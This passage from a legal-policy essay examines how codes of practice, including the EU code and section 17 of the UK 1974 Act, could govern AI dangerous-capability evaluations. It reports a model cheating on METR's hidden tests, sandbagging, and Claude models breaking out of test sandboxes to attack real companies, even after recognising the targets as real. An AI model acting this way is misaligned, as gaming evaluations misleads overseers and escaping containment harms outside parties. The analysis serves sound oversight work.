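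The difference would decide a case in which experts disagree and nobody can tell whether the developer's internal tests were good enough. Under section 17, on HSE's reading, the developer would be convicted. Under the EU Act, it should escape the fine, but it still would not have shown that its means of compliance were adequate, so the Commission could keep asking for information or have its own experts test the model. If those experts found that the model could do far more than the developer had reported, the Commission would have the evidence it had lacked.

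The Commission also has the advantage of being both investigator and decision-maker. Before imposing a fine, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the reply, but no independent judge sees the case until the developer challenges the decision. A British regulator, by contrast, must persuade a court before there is any penalty. EU judges can change the amount of the fine as they see fit, but they have traditionally been reluctant to substitute their own view for the Commission's on complex technical questions. If they take the same approach to model evaluations, a developer will have its best chance of proving that its tests were adequate while the AI Office is still asking questions.

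## Showing that one AI model evaluation is as good as another

A developer defending its own tests to the AI Office needs something to compare them with, and the obvious choice is the Code's Safety and Security chapter. The chapter describes the qualities of a good evaluation but doesn't prescribe particular tasks, a pass mark or a number of attempts. Testers also don't know in advance what a model can do, so they can't easily tell which of two tests measured its abilities more accurately.

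### What the Code requires of an evaluation

Signatories of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) must assess at least four risks: that a model could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, that it could help with large-scale cyberattacks, that it could manipulate large numbers of people, and that humans could lose control of it. Measure 3.2 requires "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations. Developers can choose among question sets, simulated tasks, adversarial testing and human uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. They must also do some open-ended testing to find unexpected abilities.

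The Code's appendix on evaluations sets the standard for the full assessment before a model's release. It requires scientific rigour, which has three parts. Internal validity means the result is accurate for the test itself. A developer can support it by using enough tasks, repeating them under different conditions and keeping the answers out of the training data. External validity means the result is a reasonable guide to how the model would behave outside the test. Reproducibility means someone else could get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

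Testers must also use state-of-the-art elicitation, so that they don't overlook abilities and the model can't hide them by deliberately underperforming ("sandbagging"). At a minimum, they must try as hard as the people who might misuse the model, and give it the tools it is likely to have in normal use. If those people could retrain the model to stop it refusing requests, the testers should do so too.

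Some requirements are more concrete. The team should combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. Its members can show this expertise with, for example, a PhD or three years of relevant work. The team needs enough computing power, and enough engineers to find software faults that make the model look weaker than it is. Where appropriate, it should see the model's internal calculations and written reasoning, and test the version with the fewest safeguards. At least 20 business days is suitable for most evaluations.

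Signatories must also bring in qualified evaluators who have no financial, operational or management dependence on them. They may proceed without such evaluators if they search early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and still fail to appoint anyone. They must then allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the model's risks are acceptable.

The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model. For example, a developer might release a smaller version of a model that it has already put through the full assessment. The smaller model must score no higher than the original on relevant benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks), apart from negligible differences and minor increases that add no material risk. The developer must also not foresee any materially different way for it to cause serious harm,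 or know of any feature that would make it more dangerous.

This exception will rarely help with a developer's most capable new model, which will normally outscore its predecessors. Another weakness is that a model on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 can serve as the reference even if nobody evaluated it as the Code now requires, provided the developer knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

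Under this exception, the developer compares two models on the same tests. The Code contains no method for comparing two tests of the same model, which the developer would have to do to defend its own evaluation.

### When a signatory may use another method

The Code leaves the choice of tasks open, so a developer that writes its own hacking tasks has not necessarily departed from it. Disputes are more likely to be about the quality of the evaluation, for example if the developer used weaker elicitation than its rivals, gave its testers only a week or used no outside evaluators.

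The appendix on evaluations has no general clause allowing equivalent methods, but the part of the Code on protecting models from theft does. A signatory that departs from a listed security measure must adopt "alternative security mitigations that achieve the respective mitigation objectives". This test is workable because the Code pairs each measure with an objective, such as preventing people from copying a model's parameters to unmanaged devices, and an expert can judge whether a different security system would achieve it. But the objective of an evaluation is to find out what the model can do, and an expert cannot check the answer without evaluating the model again.

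The European Commission's text comes closer to an equivalence rule in two of its recitals. Under recital (a), signatories will often need the state of the art, unless a less advanced method is enough to rule out a risk conclusively. A few simple questions might meet that condition for a model that cannot write working code. The condition is very hard to meet for a more capable model, because its failures may only mean that the testers did not elicit its abilities.

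Recital (f) treats a different, more efficient method as an advance in the state of the art if the provider can show that it achieves "equal or superior safety or security outcomes". But a recital does not exempt anyone from a measure, and outcomes are a poor way to judge an evaluation, because if a model turns out to be harmless, a careless test of it has the same outcome as a careful one.

### Comparing tests by their chance of detection

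A better way to compare two evaluations would be to ask how likely each is to reveal a dangerous ability that the model has. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task with chance *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that *n* attempts reveal the ability is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* is 5 per cent, ten attempts have a 40 per cent chance of revealing the ability and 50 attempts have a 92 per cent chance. Now suppose that a developer saves money with simpler prompts, which halve *p* to 2.5 per cent:

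| Chance of success on each attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 102 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 40 per cent | 92 per cent | 99 per cent |
| 2.5 per cent | 22 per cent | 72 per cent | 92 per cent |

With the simpler prompts, 50 attempts reveal the ability only 72 per cent of the time, and the developer needs about 102 to get back to 92 per cent. The developer could therefore argue that 102 attempts with simple prompts are as good as 50 with better ones. If attempts are cheap to run and good prompts take weeks to write, this might be a sensible saving.

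Developers already report repeated attempts. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares companies' published practices with the Code, mentions results based on five attempts in tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. If *p* is 5 per cent, five attempts at a single task would reveal the ability only 23 per cent of the time, although an evaluation with many tasks gives more chances to find it.

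Extra attempts cannot make up for every weakness in an evaluation. If the model needs a certain piece of software to complete the task and the testers do not supply it, *p* is zero, and even a thousand attempts will not show that the model can do the task.

### Why the developer cannot do the sum

To use the formula, the developer would have to know *p*, which is roughly what the evaluation is meant to find out. If the model fails 50 times in a row, the developer can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only values of *p* above about 6 per cent. A model with a *p* of 1 per cent would fail all 50 attempts about 60 per cent of the time, but a criminal who made 500 attempts with it would have a 99 per cent chance of at least one success.

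The effect of elicitation is just as uncertain. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes testing models at the upper limit of their abilities as "far from straightforward". A developer can measure whether one set of prompts works better than another, but not how far both fall short of the best possible prompts. Someone may find a much better prompt a month after the model's release. A laboratory can check any method of treating water by counting the bacteria in it, but testers have no comparable way to count the abilities they have missed.

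Even a direct comparison of two methods takes a lot of testing. Suppose the developer tries its own method on 100 hacking tasks and a rival method on another 100 from the same pool, and the model solves 30 each time. The true success rates could plausibly differ by about 13 percentage points in either direction. To narrow that to 5 points, the developer would need about 650 tasks for each method. It could use fewer by trying both methods on the same tasks, but it would still have to run the method it wanted to avoid, and the result might not hold for its next model.

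### One model with three scores

Scoring can matter as much as elicitation. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported on its attempt to measure the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). This is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. But the model often cheated, more than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. On others, it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests that would mark its work.

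| How METR counted attempts that involved cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range where METR's tasks are reliable |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same model and tasks. METR does not consider any of them robust. It also thinks the prompts and exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so two competent testers might get different results even if they agreed on how to score them.

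How to score an answer the model stole depends on what the test is for. The answer should count as a failure if the test measures how well the model writes software, but the theft may be the most relevant evidence if the test measures whether the model can break into computer systems. A developer that chose the scoring rule after seeing the results could pick whichever score suited it, so it should fix the rule in advance and keep the logs for others to rescore.

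METR still concluded that the model's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art. METR based this on the long-term trend in AI and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. The judgment seems reasonable, but a developer could hardly use it to prove that one test is equivalent to another.

Simpler tests have scoring problems too. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model's score may depend on whether the scorer uses the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers or the text it writes.

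Models may also recognise that they are being tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment, and worries that future models could learn to evade detection. If a model with a *p* of 5 per cent held back on nine attempts out of ten, its apparent *p* would be 0.5 per cent, and 50 attempts would have only a 22 per cent chance of revealing the ability. If it held back whenever it recognised a test, a few attempts at a more realistic test could reveal more than thousands at an obvious one. Testers can look for signs of this in the model's written reasoning, but they may miss them.

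### What public benchmarks cover

Developers could avoid some of these arguments by all using the same public benchmarks. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examined how well such benchmarks cover the Code's risks. The researchers chose five benchmarks from the tests that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google had reported using, and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam. The six benchmarks contained 194,955 questions in total.

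The researchers used a language model to sort the questions by which of the capabilities and tendencies listed in the Code each one tested. To check the sorting, they labelled 597 questions by hand. They tried three models and used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which matched their labels most closely. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it scored 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies.

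The researchers then decided which capabilities and tendencies contribute to each of the four risks, because the Code does not link them:

| Risk | Questions counted as relevant | Share of all questions | Questions that test a dangerous capability directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2 per cent | 642, on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 3,396 | 1.7 per cent | 17 |
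| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8 per cent | 31 |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4 per cent | 16, on autonomy and self-reasoning |

No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research. The 88.2 per cent for manipulation is much less impressive than it looks, because most of those questions are about false statements or social bias. Many are ordinary exam questions on which the study counts a wrong answer as a sign that the model makes things up.

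The choice of benchmarks limits what the study can show. The researchers deliberately left out coding tests and also omitted the SecureBio tests, although their table lists OpenAI and Anthropic as using them. These omissions partly explain the low counts for hacking and biological weapons. The researchers acknowledge that the study leaves out confidential evaluations by outside testers. Counting questions is also a crude measure, since 50 realistic break-ins could reveal more about hacking than thousands of quiz questions.

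The study's result is still useful if read narrowly. A developer could not use scores on these general benchmarks, high or low, in place of a serious evaluation of the Code's risks. The gaps are so large that errors by the language model are unlikely to change that. The study does not rule out that good tests for dangerous capabilities exist.

### Outside evaluators without a common standard

If scores cannot show which test is better, the AI Office might rely on the judgment of independent experts. However, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites surveys of the field which found that auditors lack shared standards, tools and legal protections, while developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form.

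The rules also provide for outside evaluation less often than the Code might suggest. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 136 provisions and found that 90 provided for self-assessment and only 30 allowed for an independent third party. Human uplift testing appeared in two documents, the EU Code and a 2024 paper by the British institute. A developer that wanted to show that its uplift study met an international norm would have very little to compare it with.

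*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, while at the highest they can rule out significant deception. The paper describes the lowest level as the best of current practice and the top two as not yet feasible. Several of its authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments and might benefit from more demand for audits, but that gives them no obvious reason to understate what auditors can do today.

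Raza and colleagues convert each test's score to a scale from 0 (unacceptable) to 4 (excellent) to make different tests easier to compare. This would help officials read a long report, but two tests that both gave a model a safety score of 3 might have very different chances of revealing an ability to hack. Their proposal to assess each test's validity, reliability and reproducibility separately from the model's score is more promising. They have not yet tried the framework in practice.

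American states have begun to regulate evaluators. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that California passed a law in September 2026 under which the state can designate organisations with expertise, independence and documented methods. The law does not require developers to use these organisations. Illinois will require large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. Many of the state bills acknowledge that standards for assessing AI tools, or the organisations that verify them, do not yet exist.

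In the same month, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators access similar to that of company employees. That could allow much better testing, but Kalkar and colleagues warn that tensions over publishing the findings already threaten the evaluators' independence.

METR's report shows why publication matters. OpenAI gave METR a version of the model without some of its restrictions and the model's raw reasoning, but had the right to review and approve the report. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result. But OpenAI could have blocked any conclusions that depended on confidential information, so METR advises readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

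### What officials can check

An official who has to assess a developer's evaluation can still check a good deal of it:

| Part of the evaluation | Can an official check it? | How |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts, tools and computing budget | Yes | Read the logs and settings |
| Staff and time | Yes | Ask for qualifications, contracts and dates |
| Access and model version | Yes | Compare the testers' access records with the version released |
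| Independence of outside evaluators | Mostly | Find out who paid them and who could block publication |
| Scoring | Partly | Rescore a sample of attempts under another rule |
| Elicitation compared with another method | Partly | Try both on the same model and tasks |
| How close the testers came to the model's limit | Not yet | Nobody knows the limit |
| Whether the model held back | Not yet | Its written reasoning may offer clues |
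| Whether the tasks represent real dangers | Not yet | Experts can give opinions, but they have no agreed measure |

The Code already requires signatories to supply much of the checkable material. The Model Report must include all relevant results and explain how the developer elicited the model and scored the tests. It must also contain at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

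Five samples are enough to show what a test was like, but too few to audit the scoring. Suppose the developer wrongly marked 2 per cent of the attempts as failures. Five random samples would have about a 10 per cent chance of including at least one of these mistakes, while 200 would have about a 98 per cent chance. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and should do so when the scoring is disputed.

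These checks are better at exposing a bad evaluation than at proving that a good one is equivalent to another. If a developer gave its model no tools and only one attempt at each task, and gave its testers two days, an official could reject the results without a theory of equivalence. But a developer could employ well-qualified staff, give them a month and keep perfect logs, and still test the model on tasks that are little like a real attack.

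Some evidence about the uncheckable parts may emerge after a model's release. Under the Code, signatories must normally give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to a corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories generally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. If the evaluators find a dangerous ability that the developer's tests missed, officials will know that those tests fell short. A record of such misses across several models could show which evaluation methods tend to work, though too late to inform the decisions to release those models.

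## Whether the section 17 rule would suit a code for AI model evaluations

The codes differ most in what happens when someone departs from them:

| Code | Underlying duty | Effect of following it | Effect of departing from it | Who proves what | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British approved codes (section 17) | Safety duties in the 1974 Act and regulations | Useful evidence, but no immunity | The matter counts as proved unless the court is satisfied that the accused complied another way | Prosecutor proves the departure; accused proves the alternative (HSE's view) | Criminal court |
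| Irish codes | Safety duties in the 2005 Act | Evidence for the accused | Evidence against the accused | Prosecutor proves a breach; accused proves that it could not reasonably have done more | Criminal court |
| Australian model law codes | To do what is reasonably practicable | Evidence | Evidence | Prosecutor proves the whole offence | Criminal court |
| Codes in Queensland and New South Wales | To follow the code or match its protection | Satisfies section 26A, but perhaps not the general duty | An offence unless the other method protects at least as well | Unsettled | Criminal court |
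| UK Corporate Governance Code | To report on the Code under the Listing Rules | Nothing to explain | Company must disclose the departure and give reasons | Nobody has to prove anything | Shareholders |
| Ofcom's codes | To take proportionate steps to protect users | Counts as compliance | No liability for that alone, but the provider must record its alternative | Provider explains; Ofcom must find a breach before it fines | Ofcom |
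| EU General-Purpose AI Code | Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act | Evidence of compliance, but no presumption | Provider must show adequate means of its own | Provider demonstrates its means; Commission proves an infringement before it fines | Commission, then the EU courts |

Nobody appears to have proposed the section 17 rule for AI evaluations. The nearest proposal is from Brundage and colleagues, who want a body to oversee AI auditors, with standards subject to final approval by the government. They do not discuss how a court should treat a developer that departs from those standards. The case for the rule therefore has to rely on the reasons that support it in workplace safety.

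Suppose Parliament passes an Act that requires developers of the most capable models to carry out "suitable and sufficient" evaluations for dangerous capabilities, and to contain those evaluations so that they harm nobody outside. A regulator approves a code with a minister's consent, and the Act copies section 17. The argument for this arrangement has seven premises:

1. Developers have a binding duty to evaluate their models.
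2. Good practice is settled enough to write down.
3. A prosecutor can prove that a developer departed from the code.
4. The developer knows more about its tests than the regulator does.
5. A court or regulator can judge whether the developer's alternative was good enough.
6. The regulator can revise the code before it goes out of date.
7. The burden on the developer is fair, given the penalty.

### The duty and the contents of the code

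The rule needs a binding duty because section 17 itself creates no offence. Parliament could write such a duty, as the EU did in Article 55, but its wording would determine how useful the section 17 rule was. Insurance Day's *Defence of reasonable practicability* explains that under sections 2 and 3 of the 1974 Act the prosecution need only prove a risk of injury, not specific breaches. If the AI statute copied that structure, the section 17 rule would add little.

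The section 17 rule would have more effect if the duty were to carry out a "suitable and sufficient" evaluation, but a developer could object that this standard is too harsh without an exception for what is not reasonably practicable. HSE reads "shall" in a safety statute as imposing an absolute obligation, which a defendant cannot escape by showing that compliance was difficult or even impossible. An absolute duty to find everything a model can do would make every developer guilty, because no developer can find it all. But an evaluation can be suitable and sufficient without being perfect. A court could judge it by what competent testers knew at the time, much as the majority in *Baker* judged the noise in knitting factories.

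The EU Code is the best evidence that good practice is settled enough to write down, since it already gives figures for testing time, testers' experience and the search for outside evaluators. However, Brundage and colleagues describe the standards for how developers work with outside assessors as "nascent". Most of the terms are in contracts that the public rarely sees. An approved code could turn a few companies' practices into something close to law. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that the EU could weaken the limits on AI agents by relying on industry to help write standards and by leaving discretion to providers.

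The regulator could answer part of this objection by approving a short code on keeping records, controlling access and isolating dangerous tests. Testers agree enough about these matters for a regulator to write provisions on them, but not about which tasks or prompts to use.

### Proving the departure and knowing the facts

A prosecutor should find it easier to prove a departure from the code in software testing than in many workplaces, because computers can log every prompt, tool and attempt. For example, a log could show that a developer made one attempt at each task when the code calls for ten. Departures are harder to prove when the code uses terms such as "appropriate" or "state-of-the-art". If experts disagree about what the state of the art is, a prosecutor can hardly prove beyond reasonable doubt that a developer fell short of it.

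The regulator could set numerical requirements where possible and make keeping logs a separate provision, so that a developer that deleted its logs would have departed from the code. Numerical requirements make departures easier to prove, but they go out of date sooner than descriptive ones, so the code would need more frequent revision.

The fourth premise, about who knows more, is one of the reasons the Court of Appeal gave in *Davies* for making an employer prove its defence. The premise applies at least as well to AI developers. A developer knows the precise conditions of an evaluation and whether anyone softened or withheld unfavourable findings, but Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely reveals either.

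The developer may not know what the model can do, and that is often what the dispute is about. A defender of the rule could reply that somebody has to bear the risk of this ignorance, and that the developer chose to depart from the code when it could have run the code's tests alongside its own. That is a good reply if the code's tests are cheap and reliable, but a much weaker one if they cost millions of pounds to run or are no better at finding abilities than the developer's.

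### Judging the alternative and revising the code

The fifth premise holds for only part of an evaluation. A court could decide, with an expert's help, whether an unusual network design kept a model off the internet or whether an evaluator was independent of the developer. But it could not decide whether one set of prompts is as good as another at eliciting a model's abilities, and even a regulator with its own testers would find that hard.

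On HSE's reading of section 17, a developer would lose whenever the court could not tell whether its method was as good as the code's, so the rule would in practice make the code compulsory for elicitation. One could defend this result if the official method works, on the grounds that developers should use it until somebody shows that another is as good. But testers have no better way to measure what the official method misses.

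HSE has a discouraging record on revising codes, with gaps of ten years or more between overhauls. A code describes how to test models in general, so it should last longer than the conclusions of an AI audit, which Brundage and colleagues think can become misleading within days or weeks. Even so, a list of approved prompts or software tools might be useless within months.

The regulator could keep technical figures in separate guidance, as HSE does for Legionella, but section 17 would not apply to that guidance. For each provision, the regulator would therefore have to choose between giving it legal force and being able to revise it quickly.

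### Whether the burden is fair

The reasons for making an employer justify an unusual method mostly apply to an AI developer too. If the developer's evaluation misses a dangerous ability, people who had no say in the matter may be harmed.

The penalty makes these reasons less persuasive. If an AI statute copied the 1974 Act's prison sentences, a court might convict a manager because experts could not agree whether her prompts were as good as the code's. A more careful manager could not have settled the question either, since nobody has the evidence.

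Parliament could limit the offence to companies, with fines as the only penalty, and reverse the burden of proof only on questions that a defendant can realistically answer. The reversed burden seems fair with both limits, but without the second, companies would often be fined for failing to prove something that the science cannot yet settle.

The argument is therefore much stronger for provisions on how a developer runs its tests than for provisions on how well the tests bring out a model's abilities. The first kind includes provisions on containing dangerous tests, and containment went badly wrong in 2026.

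### Three break-ins during tests

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Another developer, Anthropic, then reviewed its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic checked 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access, and that in six of them a model had broken into real systems. The six runs affected three organisations, one of which was hit in four runs.

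All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into another machine on a network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt told the model that everything was a simulation and that it had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment.

In the first incident, the exercise's fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public library of Python code. It was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One system belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from that system to go further into the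 company's infrastructure. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

Suppose the imaginary statute had been in force, and its code had said that the developer should check before every hacking evaluation that the model cannot reach the internet, unless the test requires access. Under section 17 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, a departure from the code helps the prosecution only with a matter it has to prove, so the provision would be irrelevant to a charge of evaluating the models badly. If anything, the tests had shown clearly what the models could do. The prosecutor would have to rely on the separate duty to contain the evaluations.

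The departure would be easy to prove on that charge. Anthropic lists careful checks of every route to the internet among the measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. In a later post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

Anthropic would then have to show that it had contained the tests in some other way. It could point out that the tests ran on machines with no access to its customers' data or its own sensitive systems, but this did not protect other companies. The models had been through safety training, yet they ran without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic uses to prevent misuse of its public models. Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of the evaluation records afterwards. A court would almost certainly find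 the containment inadequate.

It would probably have reached the same conclusion without section 17, since three break-ins are strong evidence that the containment failed. The rule would matter more if the regulator had discovered the open connection before anyone was harmed. Six runs out of 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. If every run had been equally risky, a company that made 1,000 of them would have had a

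(1 − 6/141,006)^1,000 ≈ 0.96

chance of seeing no break-in at all. The runs were not equally risky, because four of the six came from one badly chosen company name, but the point stands that a company can run unsafe tests for a long time without an incident. With section 17, the regulator could prosecute over the missing check without first having to persuade a court that the missing check made the containment inadequate.

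### What the isolation provision would leave open

The provision would not settle who was responsible. Anthropic and Irregular could each have believed that the other had closed the connection, and section 17 applies only once the prosecutor has shown that the accused owed the duty. Anthropic says it is making its fixes as though it were entirely responsible, which is sensible but is not a legal admission. A better provision would name the company that must do the check. It could also require the developer to supervise its contractors, which Faltec failed to do with its biocide.

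It also would not address how the models behaved. In all four runs against the first company, Opus 4.7's written reasoning eventually identified the system as real, but the model continued the attack. Mythos 5's reasoning noted that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong, then concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because the calendar showed 2026. Only the research model stopped when its reasoning identified the target as real. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (a model's tendency to act as its developer intends). By the end of August, it attributed them to both. If a court had convicted Anthropic over an unchecked connection, it would have learned little about the alignment failure.

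The provision would not have covered two other incidents from the same summer. In tests by the AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet, but the testers had deliberately given it access, so the exception would apply. OpenAI's models got out by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, so a developer might have made every check in the code of practice and still have lost control of the test.

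In its August post, Anthropic lists further practices it now asks of outside testers, several of which could go into a code. Testers should keep the model's access keys outside the test environment, and have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test begins. They should also check that the exercise is solvable, because models often look for other routes when a target is offline. In the first incident, Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its simulated target before it found the real company. An automatic monitor should end any run that goes beyond its permitted scope and alert a human.

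Another item on the list shows the risk of approving a code too early. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, which must have seemed harmless. It now tells testers to give models an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of a claim that may be false. If a code approved in 2025 had included the older wording, a developer that switched to the safer version would have departed from the code. The developer could probably have justified the change, but the code would have discouraged it.

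The incidents also complicate the premise that developers know more than regulators. The earliest break-in dates from April, but Anthropic discovered none of the three until late July. Once it looked, it found them all within two days. Only Anthropic had the records, which supports putting the burden on the developer. The delay also suggests that a code should require developers to read those records.

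### Reversing the burden only for parts that officials can check

Parliament could give section 17 force to some provisions and leave the rest as ordinary evidence. The case for this depends on how often the evidence can settle a dispute. Suppose 100 developers depart from a provision, and that 60 of them have an alternative that is good enough. For isolation, assume that the evidence leads the court to the right answer in 90 per cent of cases. For elicitation, assume that it does so in only 20 per cent. In the remaining cases the court cannot tell:

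| Provision | Cases the court cannot decide | If the developer has the burden: good methods punished | If the prosecutor has the burden: poor methods that escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Elicitation | 80 | 48 | 32 |

The figures are invented, but they show why the burden of proof matters little in cases about isolation and decides most cases about elicitation. Leaving 32 poor evaluations unpunished is also troubling if some of the models are dangerous. But the regulator could order more tests or delay a release without a conviction. Uncertainty can reasonably justify those precautions, though it is a poor reason for criminal punishment.

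Under this version, section 17 would apply to isolation, records, the time and access that testers had, and the independence of outside evaluators. A court could still consider the provisions on tasks and prompts, as an Irish court considers a safety code. Developers might perfect their logs and neglect elicitation, as some listed companies comply with a code as a formality rather than explain why they departed from it. The regulator could reduce that temptation by testing some models itself. Of the possible changes to the rule, limiting it to these provisions deals most directly with the weakness in the fifth premise.

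### Explanations before the test or the release

Unlike section 17, an AI statute could require a developer to file in advance its reasons for departing from the code, along with evidence that its own method is adequate. The developer would then have to choose its method and scoring rules before it knew the results, and the regulator could object before the model reached the public.

A developer should report any departure from the code's containment rules before the test starts, and any other departure before release. Waiting until release would be too late for containment, because at least one of the models in the Anthropic incidents was still an internal research model.

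Filing an explanation would take time. Elle Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, blames regulatory friction for existing delays and cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11 per cent in the EU. Those figures alone do not show how much of the delay is due to regulation. A duty to file an explanation, with no need to wait for approval, should add little delay. The regulator's silence should not count as approval, though, or an overworked office could create a safe harbour like Ofcom's by leaving explanations unread.

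### Developers that know more than the code

A developer may learn that the code's method is not good enough. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where it could cheat. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems to improve its score. A developer that found the same tendency in a model it meant to test would have reason to use stronger isolation than an ordinary code requires.

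Section 17 cannot impose that extra duty, because it deals only with people who depart from a code. The underlying duty would have to include it by referring to what the developer knew or ought to have known, as the law of negligence did for the two better-informed companies in *Baker*.

As in that case, a company may prefer not to find out, especially if an experiment could force it to delay a profitable model. Publishing the results partly solves this problem. Once Anthropic had published its results, other developers ought to have known about them too, so its extra duty should not have put it at a disadvantage for long. A regulator could also require developers to report such findings to it.

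### Expiry dates

Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings should state their assumptions and lapse automatically if an important assumption no longer holds. They do not propose this for codes, but a regulator could adapt the idea to them. A provision on prompts might expire after a year unless the regulator renewed it, while one on keeping records might last five years. An expired provision would lose its section 17 force and become ordinary evidence.

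The expiry of a code provision would not affect existing cases, because section 17 applies to the code in force at the time of the alleged offence. A developer could not avoid the rule by delaying its trial until the provision had lapsed.

The main risk is that the regulator would renew everything without much thought, or let good provisions lapse because it lacked staff. Brundage and colleagues also recommend fresh reviews after serious incidents, which would be useful. After the July disclosures, a regulator with that power could have suspended any advice to tell models that they had no internet access, without waiting for the anniversary. Expiry dates seem worth having only for technical provisions.

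### Britain has no duty for the code to support

As of early December 2026, Britain has no statute that requires developers to evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities, and the government does not appear to have announced a frontier AI bill. Parliamentary committees have asked for one at least twice. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a wide-ranging AI bill. In November, the Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

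The Commons committee wants a new regulator, separate from the AI Security Institute, with power to pause high-risk training and testing and to delay or prohibit a model's release. The committee wants the safeguards to apply during development as well as afterwards. It lists ten weaknesses in the present arrangements, including poor controls on testing and containment. It also heard that independent evaluators have no guaranteed access to models.

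It would also require developers of designated high-risk systems to substantiate their safety claims. Like section 17, this would make the developer produce evidence, but whether or not the developer had departed from a code. The summary of its recommendations does not mention who should bear the burden of proof in a prosecution.

The government has so far preferred to amend a cybersecurity bill. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that on 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to deal with serious AI incidents and near misses. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI threats* quotes a policy lead at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, who replied that there was "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI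 developers".

A week later the government tabled an amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that secondary legislation and a consultation would follow. Commentators disagree about how far the clause goes. Elle Smith, who opposes it, says it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require developers to test their models. Miller, in *Cyber security*, an opinion article written after MPs debated the bill in late November, describes a power to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. He thinks this is too weak, partly because companies would not have to report near misses. His company monitors AI agents, so he has an interest in stricter rules.

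If Smith is right, ministers could use the clause to create something like the binding duty in the first premise, at least for models that essential services depend on, but they could not if Miller's description is complete. Neither writer mentions a code with the legal effect that section 17 gives approved codes.

The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, has since set out four "guardrails" for an international agreement, one of which is that independent experts can check how developers manage risks. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says the AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. Those standards might eventually become the contents of a code. For now, the Prime Minister is asking companies to be transparent and offering them the Institute's help with independent evaluation.

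### California makes an audit relevant evidence

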